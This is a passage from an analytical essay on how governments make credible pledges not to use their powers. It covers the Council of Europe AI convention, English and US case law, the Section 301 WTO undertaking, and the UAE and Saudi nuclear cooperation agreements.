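The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires parties to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

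Under Article 3, each party can choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence falls outside the convention. A party must address the risks from private companies' use of AI, either by applying the convention's main chapters to those companies or by taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it will do.

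The convention was not yet in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members still had to ratify. The convention could not take effect before 2027, because it enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification.

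Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. When Norway signed, it stated that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" in Chapters II to VI to these companies. The EU will apply the same chapters through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The database records no objections to any of the three declarations.

Norway and the EU came close to making a non-exercise pledge, since each declined the looser option. But the convention required them to choose, and a party can amend its declaration at any time. The EU's promise also depends on its own legislation, so amending the AI Act would change what the EU has promised to apply.

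None of the declarations limits the use of the national security exemption. The EU and Ukraine added statements about the territory that the convention covers, but no signatory has promised to apply the convention to any of its security work. Governments would give up more by making such a promise than by making the others described here, because they already want AI for intelligence and surveillance and can't predict how they will use it in ten years. Outsiders also might never learn that a party had broken the promise, because a party doesn't have to announce that it is relying on the exemption.

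A government could begin with a narrow promise modelled on Norway's sentence. For example, it could declare that it "shall apply" Chapter IV, on legal remedies, to AI systems that its border agency uses to screen travellers, even when the screening protects national security. The declaration would appear in the public list. A traveller the system turned away could then ask for a remedy, and other parties would see whether the government provided one.

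## Binding the pledging government and its successors

Most pledges, like the EU's declaration under the AI convention, depend on national law. A pledge valid in international law binds the state towards other states, but the official who decides whether to use the power follows a statute and a minister's orders. Unless national law gives the pledge some effect, she can ignore it without breaking any rule that national courts enforce.

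British courts do not apply a treaty unless Parliament has written it into domestic law. But Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from citing its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. A government can therefore act lawfully at home while breaking an international commitment. It may owe reparation to another state, but a company that relied on the pledge may have nobody to sue.

### Who can reverse a pledge at home

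| Instrument | Who can reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's statement | The minister or a successor | A day |
| Executive agreement | The president, usually alone | At once in practice, though the agreement may require notice |
| Regulation | The agency that made it, or the government above it | Usually months, but days if the agency may skip consultation |
| Statute | The legislature | Days in Britain, often years in the United States |
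| Constitutional rule | Whatever special majority the constitution requires | Usually years |

An executive agreement is an international agreement that a US president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. It can bind the United States under international law as fully as a treaty does. A later president can end it alone, and American courts are unlikely to stop her if she ignores the agreed notice period.

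An American agency that wants to change a regulation usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. But the main exemptions from these requirements cover military and foreign affairs, and the export-control statute has its own exemption. Regulations are therefore easiest to reverse in the fields where foreign governments most want a pledge.

How firmly a statute holds a government to its pledge depends on the country's constitution. A British prime minister usually controls the votes needed for repeal, and a government with a firm majority can pass an urgent bill in days. In the United States, repeal needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it, so a president who wants to break a pledge written into a statute must first persuade Congress.

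Austria put a non-exercise pledge into its constitution in 1955. Every state is free to join a military alliance, but Austria had told the Soviet Union that it would declare itself neutral once the occupying troops left. Its parliament then passed a constitutional law that bars the country from ever joining one or allowing foreign military bases on its territory. Repealing the law takes a two-thirds vote in the lower house. Austria has stayed out of NATO, probably at least as much because neutrality is popular with Austrian voters as because of the two-thirds rule.

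### The Amphitrite

In 1921, Chamberlain told MPs that his government kept its pledges. That same year, a Swedish shipping company sued the Crown over a pledge that officials had broken. During the First World War, Britain held neutral ships in its ports until other ships arrived to replace them. The company did not want to send its steamship, the Amphitrite, to Britain on those terms, so it asked the British Legation in Stockholm for an assurance. The Legation replied, on instructions, that Britain would release the ship if it brought a full cargo with at least 60 per cent approved goods.

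The ship made one voyage and the authorities let it go. Before a second voyage, the owners asked again, received the same assurance and sent the ship with an approved cargo. This time the authorities refused to let it leave. The owners eventually sold the ship to limit their losses and claimed damages.

Mr Justice Rowlatt dismissed the claim. He accepted that the government can bind itself by a commercial contract and must pay damages if it breaks one, but he thought the Legation had made no such contract, because it had only stated what the government intended to do with a particular ship. He also gave the broader reason that made the case famous: "it is not competent for the Government to fetter its future executive action". That action had to depend on the needs of the community at the time. He compared the shipowners to public servants, whom the Crown could dismiss at will because ministers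 had to be free to do without them.

The ruling was hard on the owners, who had twice asked for an assurance and had done what it required. The exchange also looked much like a bargain, since Britain received a cargo it wanted. If a government can escape any promise that affects public welfare, careful foreigners will trust all its promises less, including those that would help it in a war.

English judges have narrowed the principle but not abandoned it. In 1949 Mr Justice Denning held the Crown to a War Office letter accepting that an army officer's disability was due to his service. The officer had relied on the letter and so had not collected his own medical evidence. Denning wrote that Rowlatt had not needed his broader reason, because the Legation had made no binding promise. He thought "executive necessity" should excuse the Crown only where the contract, properly read, allowed for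 it. Two years later the House of Lords rejected Denning's wider view of officials' assurances and held that such an assurance could not override a statutory prohibition.

In 1960 the Court of Appeal held that a tenant of Crown land still had to pay rent after a minister requisitioned the land under wartime powers, because an ordinary lease contains no implied promise that the Crown will not use its public powers. Lord Justice Devlin doubted whether even an express promise would have been valid.

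Modern claimants often rely instead on "legitimate expectation", a rule of public law under which a court can hold an authority to a clear promise unless a sufficient public interest justifies breaking it. In 1999 the Court of Appeal used it to protect Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman. Her health authority had promised her and a few others a home for life, then decided to close the building.

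The Chagos islanders had less success. Britain had removed them by 1973 to make way for an American military base. In 2000 the foreign secretary, Robin Cook, announced that they could return to the outlying islands. In 2004 the government took this right away by an Order in Council, which ministers can obtain without a vote in Parliament. The House of Lords upheld the order in 2008 by three votes to two. The majority found that Cook had made no clear promise about the future, and thought that defence and diplomatic interests would have justified breaking one in any case.

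English courts are therefore more willing to enforce a government's promise about a care home than one about defence, the subject of most non-exercise pledges. Judges elsewhere still refer to the 1921 ruling. vLex's page on *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* lists a South African case from 2015 that does so.

The same reasoning could have applied to Chamberlain's promise to German depositors. The promise probably bound Britain towards Germany, but Rowlatt could have treated "not intend to exercise" as another statement of intention about a matter of state, in which case the depositor would have lost.

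### Paying for a change in the law

American courts have protected people who relied on a government promise while leaving the government free to change its policy. The leading case, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), arose from the collapse of many American savings banks, or thrifts, in the 1980s. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the federal agency that insured their deposits lacked the money to close all the failing thrifts, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over.

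In return, the regulators offered an accounting concession. If a buyer took over a thrift with assets worth $100 million and debts of $130 million, it could record the $30 million shortfall as an asset called goodwill and count that towards its legally required capital. Without this concession, the merged thrift might have broken the capital rules on its first day.

In 1989 Congress sharply limited the use of goodwill, which left some merged thrifts with too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three thrifts whose claims later reached the Supreme Court. The thrifts asked for damages rather than a return to the old rules, because the government had promised them a particular treatment and could no longer provide it.

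The government relied on two doctrines. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts do not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to change the law, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government as a contractor does not have to pay when a public and general law happens to prevent it from performing. In a 1925 case, for example, a man who had bought silk from the army could not recover his losses when the government, which then ran the railways, stopped them from carrying silk.

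Neither defence succeeded. Four justices held that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply, because awarding damages would not stop Congress from using its power. The contracts had assigned the risk of a rule change to the government, so it was "liable in damages for breach", according to the holding quoted in the Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Winstar Corp*. The same four justices rejected the sovereign acts defence, partly because the government had accepted the risk it was now using as an excuse.

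Three other justices agreed with the result for different reasons, and two dissented. The Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* describes Justice Breyer, one of the four in the plurality, as doubting that the unmistakability doctrine was ever meant to displace ordinary contract rules. Justice Scalia, writing for the three who agreed only with the result, thought that the sovereign acts doctrine had "little if any independent legal force". Because no full set of reasons won a majority, a drafter should state explicitly that the government will pay if the law changes.

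The same technique might have helped the Amphitrite's owners. Britain's promise to release the ship limited what the government could do in a war. If Britain had instead promised to pay a daily sum for as long as it held the ship, the authorities would have been free to keep it, and the promise would have looked much more like the commercial contracts that Rowlatt was willing to enforce.

Damages are a poor substitute when the beneficiary needs what the pledge was meant to secure. A hospital that loses its only supplier of a medicine cannot treat patients with a court award. Awards can also take years. The Supreme Court decided *Winstar* seven years after Congress changed the rules, and lower courts still had to calculate the damages.

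### The Section 301 undertaking

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, impose duties on the goods of countries whose trade practices break agreements or are unfair. WTO members must use the organisation's dispute procedure, and wait for its findings, to determine that another member has broken WTO rules. But the statute required the USTR to determine within 18 months whether another country was denying US rights, even if the WTO procedure had not finished.

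The European Commission's *WT/DS152* records the EU's complaint about these strict time limits. The panel that heard the complaint published its report, the WTO's *United States* (1999), in December 1999, and WTO members adopted it the next month. The panel found that 17 of the 26 cases that had led to WTO rulings had taken more than 18 months. The Trade Representative would therefore sometimes have to decide before the WTO had ruled. She could decide that no violation had occurred, but the statute also allowed her to decide that one had.

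The United States argued that a law with this much discretion could not breach WTO rules, because officials could always use it lawfully. The panel disagreed. In its view, WTO rules gave governments and traders a guarantee against one-sided findings, and a statute that reserved the right to make them removed that guarantee. Faced with that threat, traders might buy extra insurance or leave the market. The panel wrote that the threat "can be as damaging on the market-place as the action itself". Chamberlain had made a similar point about German deposits in London.

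The panel compared the United States to a farmer who has agreed with his neighbours to call the police about trespassers, but puts up a sign warning that he may shoot them. The farmer can repair the damage by adding a line to the sign that exempts his neighbours. The panel found the equivalent of that line in a Statement of Administrative Action, which the president sent to Congress in 1994 with the bill approving the WTO agreements. In the statement, the administration promised to find that another member had violated American rights under those agreements only on the basis of findings that the WTO had adopted. Congress approved the statement together with the agreements, in a provision now in the U.S. Code, and the statement recorded an expectation that future administrations would follow it.

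American lawyers repeated the undertaking to the panel in answer to what it called its "very insistent questions". The panel checked that the lawyers had authority to speak for the United States and had intended other members to rely on their words. It cited the French nuclear tests judgment but did not find that the United States had taken on a new obligation, since WTO rules already forbade the conduct. The promise concerned a power that only American law allowed, so it was not strictly a non-exercise pledge, but it shows how well such a promise can restrain officials at home.

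The undertaking was effective because the statute left officials a choice. An administration can promise how it will use its discretion, but the panel noted that the administration cannot satisfy the WTO by promising to disobey its own country's law. If the statute had required early findings of violation, only Congress could have fixed the problem.

The undertaking had two weaknesses that were already visible in 1999. First, the administration had assured Congress in the same Statement of Administrative Action that the WTO agreements need not make future presidents more reluctant to impose Section 301 sanctions "that may be inconsistent with U.S. trade obligations". The panel admitted the tension and resolved it in favour of the undertaking, relying on the American rule that courts should read ambiguous laws consistently with the country's international obligations. But an administration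 that wanted to impose sanctions could have quoted the assurance to Congress instead. Second, Congress had provided that no WTO rule inconsistent with an American law would have effect in the United States.

The other weakness was that an administration could easily withdraw the undertaking. The panel replied that a legislature can also repeal a statute, though it conceded in a footnote that administrative decisions are easier to change. It therefore said that if any branch of the American government repudiated or removed the undertaking, the finding that Section 301 complied with WTO rules "would no longer be warranted".

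### The tariffs on China

For years the United States mostly kept to the WTO procedure. Bloomberg's *China Wins Section 301 WTO Case* (2020) reports that Section 301 largely fell out of favour in the 1990s, after the United States agreed to use that procedure before retaliating. But the power remained, and in an account of its work in 2004, USTR described US trade laws, including Section 301, as a way to address problems outside the scope of the WTO.

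In March 2018 the Trade Representative published the results of a Section 301 investigation into China's policies on technology transfer and intellectual property. From 6 July the United States charged an extra 25 per cent tariff on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year. In September it added a 10 per cent tariff on another $200 billion of imports, and in May 2019 raised that rate to 25 per cent.

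The tariffs rested partly on Section 301(b), according to China's complaint, as quoted in the WTO's *United States — Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* (2020). This subsection allows action against "unreasonable" foreign practices even if they violate no American legal right. The 1994 undertaking did not cover such action, because the administration had promised only to wait for the WTO before finding a violation of WTO agreements. American lawyers told the panel in USTR's *U.S. First Written Submission* (2019) that the matter was "not a WTO issue", and in its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2020) that China's conduct "is not addressed by current WTO rules".

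This gap had long been visible. The 1999 panel mentioned an earlier American investigation into whether Japanese practices on car parts were "unreasonable", but set it aside because the EU's complaint did not cover such findings. The United States could thus impose tariffs after a finding of unfairness instead of a finding of violation, and these could harm a foreign exporter just as much.

The tariffs still had to comply with other WTO rules. The 2020 panel found that they discriminated against China and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised. The American lawyers defended them as necessary to protect public morals against theft and coercion, but did not explain to the panel's satisfaction how taxing the chosen products would serve that aim. They also argued that the two countries had settled the matter outside the WTO, but China denied this and the panel rejected the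 argument.

Nobody ruled on whether the United States had broken its undertaking. China's first request for talks, in April 2018, cited the rule against one-sided findings, according to USTR's *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China*, but China asked the panel for findings only on the tariffs. It probably preferred the easier case, since anyone could compare the new rates with the promised ones. The United States appealed the panel's report to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so WTO members could not adopt the report. USTR still lists the dispute as pending.

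No administration appears to have formally withdrawn the undertaking, and the United States can plausibly claim that it kept to the wording in 2018. But exporters lost the protection they had wanted from sudden American tariffs as soon as an administration wanted to act on grounds that the undertaking did not cover. USTR later credited its actions with producing the trade agreement that China signed in January 2020, so it had reason to think that abandoning past restraint had worked.

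Even a clear breach would have been hard to punish. The 1999 panel said the United States would lose its favourable finding if it broke the pledge, but another member would have had to bring a new case to take advantage of this. By 2020 the United States could have blocked the result of that case by appealing.

Congress never wrote the undertaking into Section 301. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024), mandatory action still depends on the Trade Representative's own determination that another country is denying American rights.

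### What a legislature can add

A legislature can limit the executive's discretion by law. The 1999 panel suggested that Congress could either let the Trade Representative wait until WTO proceedings ended or forbid her to find a violation before then. Either change would have survived a new president, because only Congress could have reversed it. To stop the 2018 tariffs as well, Congress would have had to restrict action against "unreasonable" practices by WTO members.

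A statute can also require officials to make a specific finding before they use a power. As with an emergency exception, the finding should concern a fact that others can check, such as an armed attack, rather than "the national interest". The statute should name a court that can review the finding, and close off any related provision that offers the same remedy on easier terms.

A notice period is useful only if officials must observe it. Section 301 allows the Trade Representative to delay action by up to 180 days in some circumstances but does not require a delay. A compulsory delay would give foreign companies time to find other buyers and their governments time to negotiate.

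Compensation protects private beneficiaries best when it is part of a contract. A legislature that creates a right to compensation by statute can repeal it shortly before the government uses the power, but a contract is harder to cancel. In 1934 the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not save money by abolishing its obligations under insurance policies issued to servicemen.

Requiring a vote before the government can use the power is probably the strongest of these limits. In December 2023 Congress forbade the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO, without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. The treaty lets any member leave on a year's notice, and Congress restricted that power without giving it up. Lawyers dispute whether Congress can control a president's power to leave treaties. A similar rule for tariffs or export controls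 would be easier to defend legally, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

Congress has to vote before the government uses the power. If Congress can only object afterwards, the president can veto the objection, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. A drafter can avoid the problem by providing that officials have no power to act until Congress passes a law authorising the action.

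A prior vote is less suitable when delay would defeat the measure or when the legislature is hostile to the beneficiary. The House of Commons, for example, passed the 1921 levy on German goods with very few votes against it.

### Tying the hands of the next government

Elections let voters change what their government does. If a departing government can promise that its country will not use a power for twenty years, people who later vote for a party that wants to use it may change very little. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a more general form in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. Similarly, under the British constitution, Parliament cannot normally prevent a later Parliament from repealing its laws.

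The objection is strongest when a minister who expects to lose office makes a pledge in order to frustrate her opponents. It is also strong where conditions may change unpredictably, which was Rowlatt's point about the needs of the community in wartime.

Governments routinely bind their successors, and the successors benefit. A state that could not commit later governments to repay a loan would struggle to borrow for more than a few years. Justice Souter made a related point in *Winstar*, warning that a broad reading of the unmistakability doctrine would weaken the government's practical ability to make contracts. If a new government is not bound by earlier promises, everyone who might have relied on them will distrust it. It then has to pay more for loans and supplies, and offer other states more in return for concessions.

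This reply does not justify every pledge. A loan brings in money that a later government can use, whereas a pledge may give all its benefits to the people who made it and leave the burdens to others. The reply also works better for a promise to pay compensation than for an absolute ban, because the next government can still carry out its policy if it is willing to pay.

Legislative approval reduces the democratic problem, especially if some opposition members vote in favour. An exit that a new government can use within its own term also reduces it. Suppose the departing minister's pledge requires two years' notice to withdraw, and her successors have a five-year term. They can give notice on their first day and use the power for their last three years, while investors who relied on the pledge have two years to leave. If the pledge required ten years' notice, two elections might pass before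 the voters got what they had asked for.

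## Making it costly to break the pledge

Legal limits can slow a government down, but one that badly wants to use a power will often find the votes it needs. When the parties negotiate a pledge, they can also make the consequences of breaking it worse, though every method of doing so fails in some circumstances.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

Let *G* be what the promisor would gain by using the power in a given year, and *C* what it would lose by breaking the pledge. The pledge holds for that year if

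*G* < *C*, where *C* = *T* + *R* + *F* + *D*.

*T* is lost trade, *R* is retaliation, *F* is any benefit the promisor would forfeit, such as aid that depends on the pledge, and *D* is damage to its reputation. An uncertain loss counts as its size times its probability.

Suppose State A has promised not to seize foreign deposits worth $3 billion. Seizing them would cost it $1 billion in trade and $0.3 billion in aid. A 30 per cent chance of retaliation costing $4 billion adds an expected cost of $1.2 billion. Lenders would also trust State A less and charge it another $0.2 billion in interest. The total cost of breaking the pledge, *C*, is $2.7 billion, which is less than the deposits are worth, so State A breaks it. If State A had also left $1 billion with a neutral bank, to be forfeited if it broke the pledge, *C* would be $3.7 billion and State A would keep its pledge.

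No government can calculate these amounts so exactly, least of all the damage to its reputation. The losses also have to matter to the people who decide whether to break the pledge. A minister who expects to leave office next year may care little about the interest her country pays afterwards.

### How long a pledge is likely to last

The gain from breaking a pledge changes from year to year. If *p* is the chance that it exceeds the cost in any one year, the chance that the pledge survives *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hypothetical yearly chance of 15 per cent, the pledge has about a 44 per cent chance (0.85^5) of surviving five years. If added costs cut the yearly chance to 5 per cent, its chance of surviving five years rises to about 77 per cent.

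| Yearly chance that the gain exceeds the cost | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

Small yearly risks add up over time. A pledge with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year will probably not last 30 years.

Cutting the yearly chance of a breach can require making breach much more costly, because the rarest temptations are often the largest. Suppose the gain from breaking the pledge is below $2 billion in 85 years out of 100, between $2 billion and $6 billion in ten, and higher in the other five. The parties would have to triple the cost of breach, from $2 billion to $6 billion, to cut the yearly chance from 15 to 5 per cent. State A might not accept any penalty large enough to deter a breach in the remaining five years.

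The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, that one year's outcome does not affect the next, and that the promisor breaks its pledge whenever it would gain more than it would lose. All three assumptions can be wrong. A new government may want the power much more than the old one did, which raises the risk for its whole term. Some leaders keep promises because they think they should, even when they would gain by breaking them, and others break them after misjudging what they would lose.

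The beneficiary may also not know how likely the promisor is to break the pledge each year. Suppose half of all promisors would never break their pledge and the other half have a 30 per cent chance of doing so each year. The average chance of a breach in the first year is still 15 per cent, but the chance that a pledge survives five years rises from 44 to 58 per cent. After five years without a breach, the beneficiary is probably dealing with a reliable promisor, and the chance of a breach in the sixth year is only about 4 per cent. This is a reason to give some weight to a good record if the promisor's situation has not changed.

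The most dangerous failure occurs when the cost of breaking the pledge falls just as the gain from breaking it rises. A war may stop trade between two countries, after which neither can deter the other by threatening to cut it off. A beneficiary in financial collapse may be unable to retaliate. A drafter should therefore ask how well each part of *C* would deter a breach during the crisis that the pledge is meant for.

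### Costs paid before and after

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of cost that can make a leader's commitment believable. A leader can sink costs by incurring them in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or tie her hands by ensuring that she will suffer later if she does not follow through. Fearon's main example of tied hands is punishment by a domestic audience, and experimenters have since tested how the public reacts to broken promises.

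*C* should include only the costs that a state incurs by breaking its pledge. Suppose State A spends $500 million on a port for companies from State B, and later considers seizing their goods. It has already spent the money either way, so only the prospect of losing the port's future income can deter it. State B may still learn something about *G* from the spending, since a government that planned a seizure would probably not have built the port, unless it meant the port as bait.

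Tied hands penalise a state only if it breaks its word, so they are a burden mainly to a state that does not mean to keep its pledge. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction to international bodies and noted that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling. A government that spends a year getting a treaty through its parliament has shown that it takes the treaty seriously, but the effort will not stop a later government from breaking it.

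Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two further kinds of cost, instalment costs and reducible costs. In its experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low. A deposit that the promisor recovers in stages by keeping its word resembles a reducible cost, and a finance ministry may accept it more readily than a permanent loss.

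### Ways of adding to the cost

Two states can exchange pledges, so that if one breaks its pledge, the other is freed from its own, as the United States and China did when they suspended export restrictions together. This requires no court or money. But a pledge of this kind protects a state only while the other state fears the power it has agreed not to use. If State A depends on State B's minerals, it has a reason to keep its own pledge, but also a reason to open mines elsewhere. Once those mines are producing, State A has less to lose by breaking its pledge.

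Collateral can help a weaker beneficiary. When Iran and the United States settled the hostage crisis in January 1981, $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account in the Netherlands to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran also promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans collected more than $2 billion in awards, mostly from this account, despite the hostility between the two governments. But Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s, and the tribunal held in 2000 that this was a breach. The account secured debts rather than a non-exercise pledge, but in both cases money already held by a neutral party is good security, and a promise to add more can be broken like any other promise. The promisor also has to trust whoever holds the money not to freeze it in an unrelated dispute.

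An independent arbitrator does little to penalize a breach directly. It mainly serves to establish that a breach has happened, so that the bank can release the collateral and other states can retaliate without seeming to be the aggressors. A promisor can ignore the ruling if it has no assets that others can seize. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, and more than ten years later the shareholders were still trying to collect.

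Private companies can also raise the cost of breach by investing in reliance on the pledge. A factory brings jobs, taxes and local suppliers who will object if the government drives its owner out. But the owner cannot take the factory away, so the investment raises *G* along with *C*. Britain's promise to German depositors in 1920 had the same weakness. Investment protects the beneficiary best if it is made in stages, with the most valuable part still to come, or if the factory is useless without parts from abroad.

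A promisor can also give up the physical means of using the power, which reduces the gain from breaking the pledge rather than adding a penalty. A country with no enrichment plant needs years to build one before it can make nuclear fuel, and in that time others may notice and respond. Few powers depend on equipment in this way, though. A government cannot dismantle its ability to impose a tariff, for example. A government that does dismantle equipment also loses the equipment's legitimate uses, and it can rebuild if it keeps the engineers.

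### The Emirati promise not to enrich uranium

The United Arab Emirates combined several of these devices in 2009, when it promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors use uranium enriched to a low level, but the same machines can enrich it further, to the level needed for a bomb. Reprocessing recovers plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can also be used in a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid them to enrich or reprocess under international inspection, and the UAE believed it was allowed to do both.

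American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed one on 15 January 2009, then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban. They signed the new version in May, and it entered into force on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

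Under Article 7 of the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", a term that covers enrichment and reprocessing plants. It also may not carry out activities there "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which would include research. The ban applies only within the UAE's territory, so the country could still buy a share of an enrichment plant abroad.

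Under Article 12, nothing in the agreement affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop peaceful nuclear energy in conformity with the NPT. The UAE therefore made its pledge without waiving this right.

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice, and demand the return of everything it supplied, along with any plutonium or other bomb-usable material produced with it. The United States must pay fair market value for what it takes back, so the UAE would lose supplies and electricity but not the value of the equipment. Before acting, the United States must consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it wasn't, and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give the UAE time to do so.

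The agreement runs for 30 years, but Article 7 continues after that while American-supplied items remain in the country, unless both governments agree that the items no longer have any relevant nuclear use. The UAE therefore could not free itself just by letting the agreement expire. The harshest American remedy, ending the agreement and taking back all the items, would free the UAE because Article 7 would then lapse.

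The United States made a weaker promise in return, that it "shall endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. The parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or by other means they both accept, so neither can force the other into arbitration.

The penalty was light at first, because the UAE had no reactors to lose. A South Korean consortium then built four at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE therefore has more to lose by breaking the pledge, but probably less than it seems, because the American right of return does not cover whole reactors from South Korea and the UAE can buy fuel from several countries. The larger risk is losing American parts and services and damaging its reputation with all its suppliers.

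The UAE's pledge came under strain in 2015, when a group of powers that included the United States accepted some enrichment in Iran. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him by telephone that the UAE no longer felt bound. Royce recalled him saying, "Your worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich," according to The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker*. But the head of the American nuclear security agency told Congress that he knew of no request to drop the restriction, according to Arab News' *UAE has ‘right to enrich uranium’*. Royce's account is second-hand, and the ambassador may have been complaining about Iran more than announcing a plan. The UAE did not build an enrichment plant even though Iran, its rival, was now allowed to enrich, which is mild evidence that the arrangement worked.

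### The Saudi agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia made a similar promise in 2008, when it agreed in a preliminary arrangement with Washington not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies (Arms Control Association, 2009). It did not later accept a binding ban like Article 7. By 2023 its energy minister was planning the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group that opposes the new Saudi agreement. Talks on a full agreement stalled for more than a decade because Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment and accept stricter inspections.

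The two governments declared the talks complete in November 2025, and their ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. The agreement allows enrichment of covered material if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit is 5 per cent uranium-235, or 20 per cent after another study. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, the stricter inspection agreement that the UAE had to bring into force before it could receive American nuclear exports.

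The administration could drop the Emirati conditions without changing any law, because the ban on all enrichment was a matter of policy. Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, explains that the Atomic Energy Act sets only minimum requirements, such as American consent before a partner enriches American-supplied material.

The agreement was not in force in early December 2026. Congress's review period was due to end on 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), or on 14 December, according to the Associated Press, and a Senate vote on blocking the agreement was pending. Both houses would have to vote against the agreement to block it, and President Trump could veto the result. If it was not blocked, the two governments would still have to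 exchange letters. In July, after the signing, Trump had announced that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. A Saudi official replied, "It was signed. So nothing to renegotiate," according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. But a signed agreement can still be changed, as the Emirati one was when a ban on enrichment was added after the first signing.

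The Saudi terms matter to the UAE because of a minute attached to the UAE's own agreement. In it the United States confirms that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If the United States gives one of those states better terms in a nuclear cooperation agreement, the UAE can ask for full details and for consultations on an amendment to restore equality. The Saudi agreement will count if it enters into force. The 2015 Iranian deal probably did not, because it was not an American cooperation agreement.

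The minute gives the UAE only a right to ask for changes to its agreement, although NBC Palm Springs (2026), carrying a CNN report, describes it as allowing the country to "renegotiate and amend" the agreement. Both governments must consent to any amendment, and Article 7 binds the UAE until they do. The UAE could argue that a refusal would break the promise of equal terms, but it has no tribunal to hear the argument. It may not even learn what the better terms are, because the United States owes it details only so far as American law and the agreement with the other state permit, and two side letters to the Saudi agreement are classified.

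On the substance, the UAE would have a strong case for equal treatment, because it has accepted an outright ban on enrichment, with no study and no route to enrichment through Washington's written consent. American negotiators could reply that Saudi Arabia has received only a study and still needs that consent to enrich. Senator Ed Markey predicted that the UAE "will accept nothing less", according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Markey has reason to predict the worst because he wants to block the Saudi agreement, but the UAE could want equal treatment for prestige even if it has no use for an enrichment plant.

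The minute's equal-terms clause probably made the Emirati pledge easier to give, because the UAE had less reason to fear that a rival would later get more for promising less. It also gave Washington a reason to hold other states to the same standard. But by 2026 Washington was prepared to risk the Emirati ban for a Saudi deal. The beneficiary of a pledge can therefore weaken it too, because an equal-terms clause makes the pledge depend on how the beneficiary treats other states.

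### Whether heavy penalties discourage promises

A critic could take the Saudi refusal as evidence that heavy penalties defeat their own purpose, because only states that never wanted the power will promise to give it up.

The model supports part of this. Each year the promisor either keeps the pledge and forgoes the gain from using the power, *G*, or breaks it and pays the penalty, *C*. The pledge costs it whichever is smaller. Suppose using the power would bring in $5 billion. If the penalty is $3 billion, the promisor breaks the pledge and is $3 billion worse off than if it had never made one. If the penalty is $8 billion, it keeps the pledge and forgoes $5 billion. The heavier penalty makes the pledge $2 billion more expensive for the promisor that year, so the beneficiary must offer more to get it.

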